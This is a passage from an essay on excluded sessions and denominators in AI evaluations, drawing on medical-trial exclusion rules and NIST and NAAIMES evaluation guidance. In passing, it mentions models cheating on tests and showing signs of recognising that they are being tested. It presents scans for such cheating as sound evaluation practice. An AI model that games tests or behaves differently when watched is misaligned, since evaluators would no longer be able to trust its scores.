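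CONSORT-AI, an extension for trials of medical AI, has items on poor-quality input data, such as the unusable retinal photographs in the IDx-DR trial. But in the coding evaluation above, all the losses came after the agent had started work, when input quality was no longer the issue.

In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST released *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft guide to voluntary practices for testing language models. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes some of its advice. The draft suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for each test item alongside the totals, and it lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. With item-level results, readers could add excluded sessions back in, provided the published file includes those sessions.

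In July 2026 NAAIMES, an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide that builds on the draft. The network's ten members include the US, the UK and the EU. The guide advises evaluators to keep full logs of both the tested model and the grader. When something goes wrong, it tells them to document the problem, decide whether to rerun the affected part and record the remedy. It also recommends checking an automatic grader against human judgments on a representative sample, and reporting any signs that a model had identified a possible test.

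This covers much of the record-keeping that the seven rules require. It doesn't specify which items belong in the denominator or call for evaluators to publish exclusions by reason. It also doesn't cover tests of safeguards, of AI agents or of how readily models misbehave, which are the tests where blocks and cheating matter most.

NAAIMES also tells evaluators to read transcripts, particularly those of failed runs and anomalous outputs. This risks bias because evaluators would look for faults mainly in failed runs. The automatic scans for cheating that the guide recommends partly offset this risk, since they can cover successful runs too.

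### Privacy, cost and junk data

Operators can follow these rules without storing users' private conversations, because the rules require only a count of sessions. An operator can grade a session, save the verdict and the reason for any exclusion, and delete the text. They can also merge categories that contain only a handful of people before publishing the table.

Once the session text is deleted, nobody can correct the verdicts if the grader turns out to be faulty. Sending ungraded sessions to human reviewers also lets strangers read some of the most sensitive conversations in the log. If users have refused human review, the operator should respect that, keep their sessions in the denominator as ungraded, and accept wider bounds on the reported rate.

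The expense is easier to control. NAAIMES says that outside evaluators often have few resources and that what they should do first is an open question. For excluded sessions, a sensible first step is to publish how many were excluded for each reason, which usually takes little more than a database query. People can then read the sessions themselves, starting with those excluded because of their content.

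People also don't have to read more sessions as the log grows. Suppose a million sessions include 50,000 without a verdict. If people read a random 400 of those and find 40 failures, the operator can estimate how much the 50,000 add to the overall failure rate to within about 0.15 percentage points.

The case for exclusions is strongest when the data really is junk. Even Fleming and colleagues, who are strict about exclusions, accept some after a trial has begun. They would let trialists exclude data collected at Ukrainian sites after February 2022 because of the war. In HIV-prevention trials, they would let trialists exclude whole calendar periods at the peaks of COVID-19 waves, under criteria set in advance. Neither the treatment nor anyone's knowledge of who was receiving it could have influenced these exclusions.

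They reject a similar-looking removal in a trial of a blood cancer drug that suppresses the immune system. Trialists shouldn't stop following patients who are hospitalized with COVID-19, because the drug may have contributed to their hospitalization.

The same reasoning applies to a server outage. Longer runs are more likely to be under way when the server fails, so an operator who deletes only the crashed sessions will lose long runs more often than short ones. Run length depends partly on what the agent does, so the deletion could favour one system over another. The operator should instead remove every session that started within a fixed window, including those that finished normally. If runs can last up to an hour, the window has to open an hour before the outage.

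Faulty test items are another kind of junk. Princeton University researchers found wrong answer keys in τ-bench, a test of customer service agents. An agent that solved such a task was marked wrong, so its justified confidence looked like overconfidence. When the researchers used only tasks they had verified, almost every agent scored better at predicting its own failures. Removing the faulty tasks was justified, but readers can judge how much it changed the scores only if the evaluator publishes them from before and after the removal.
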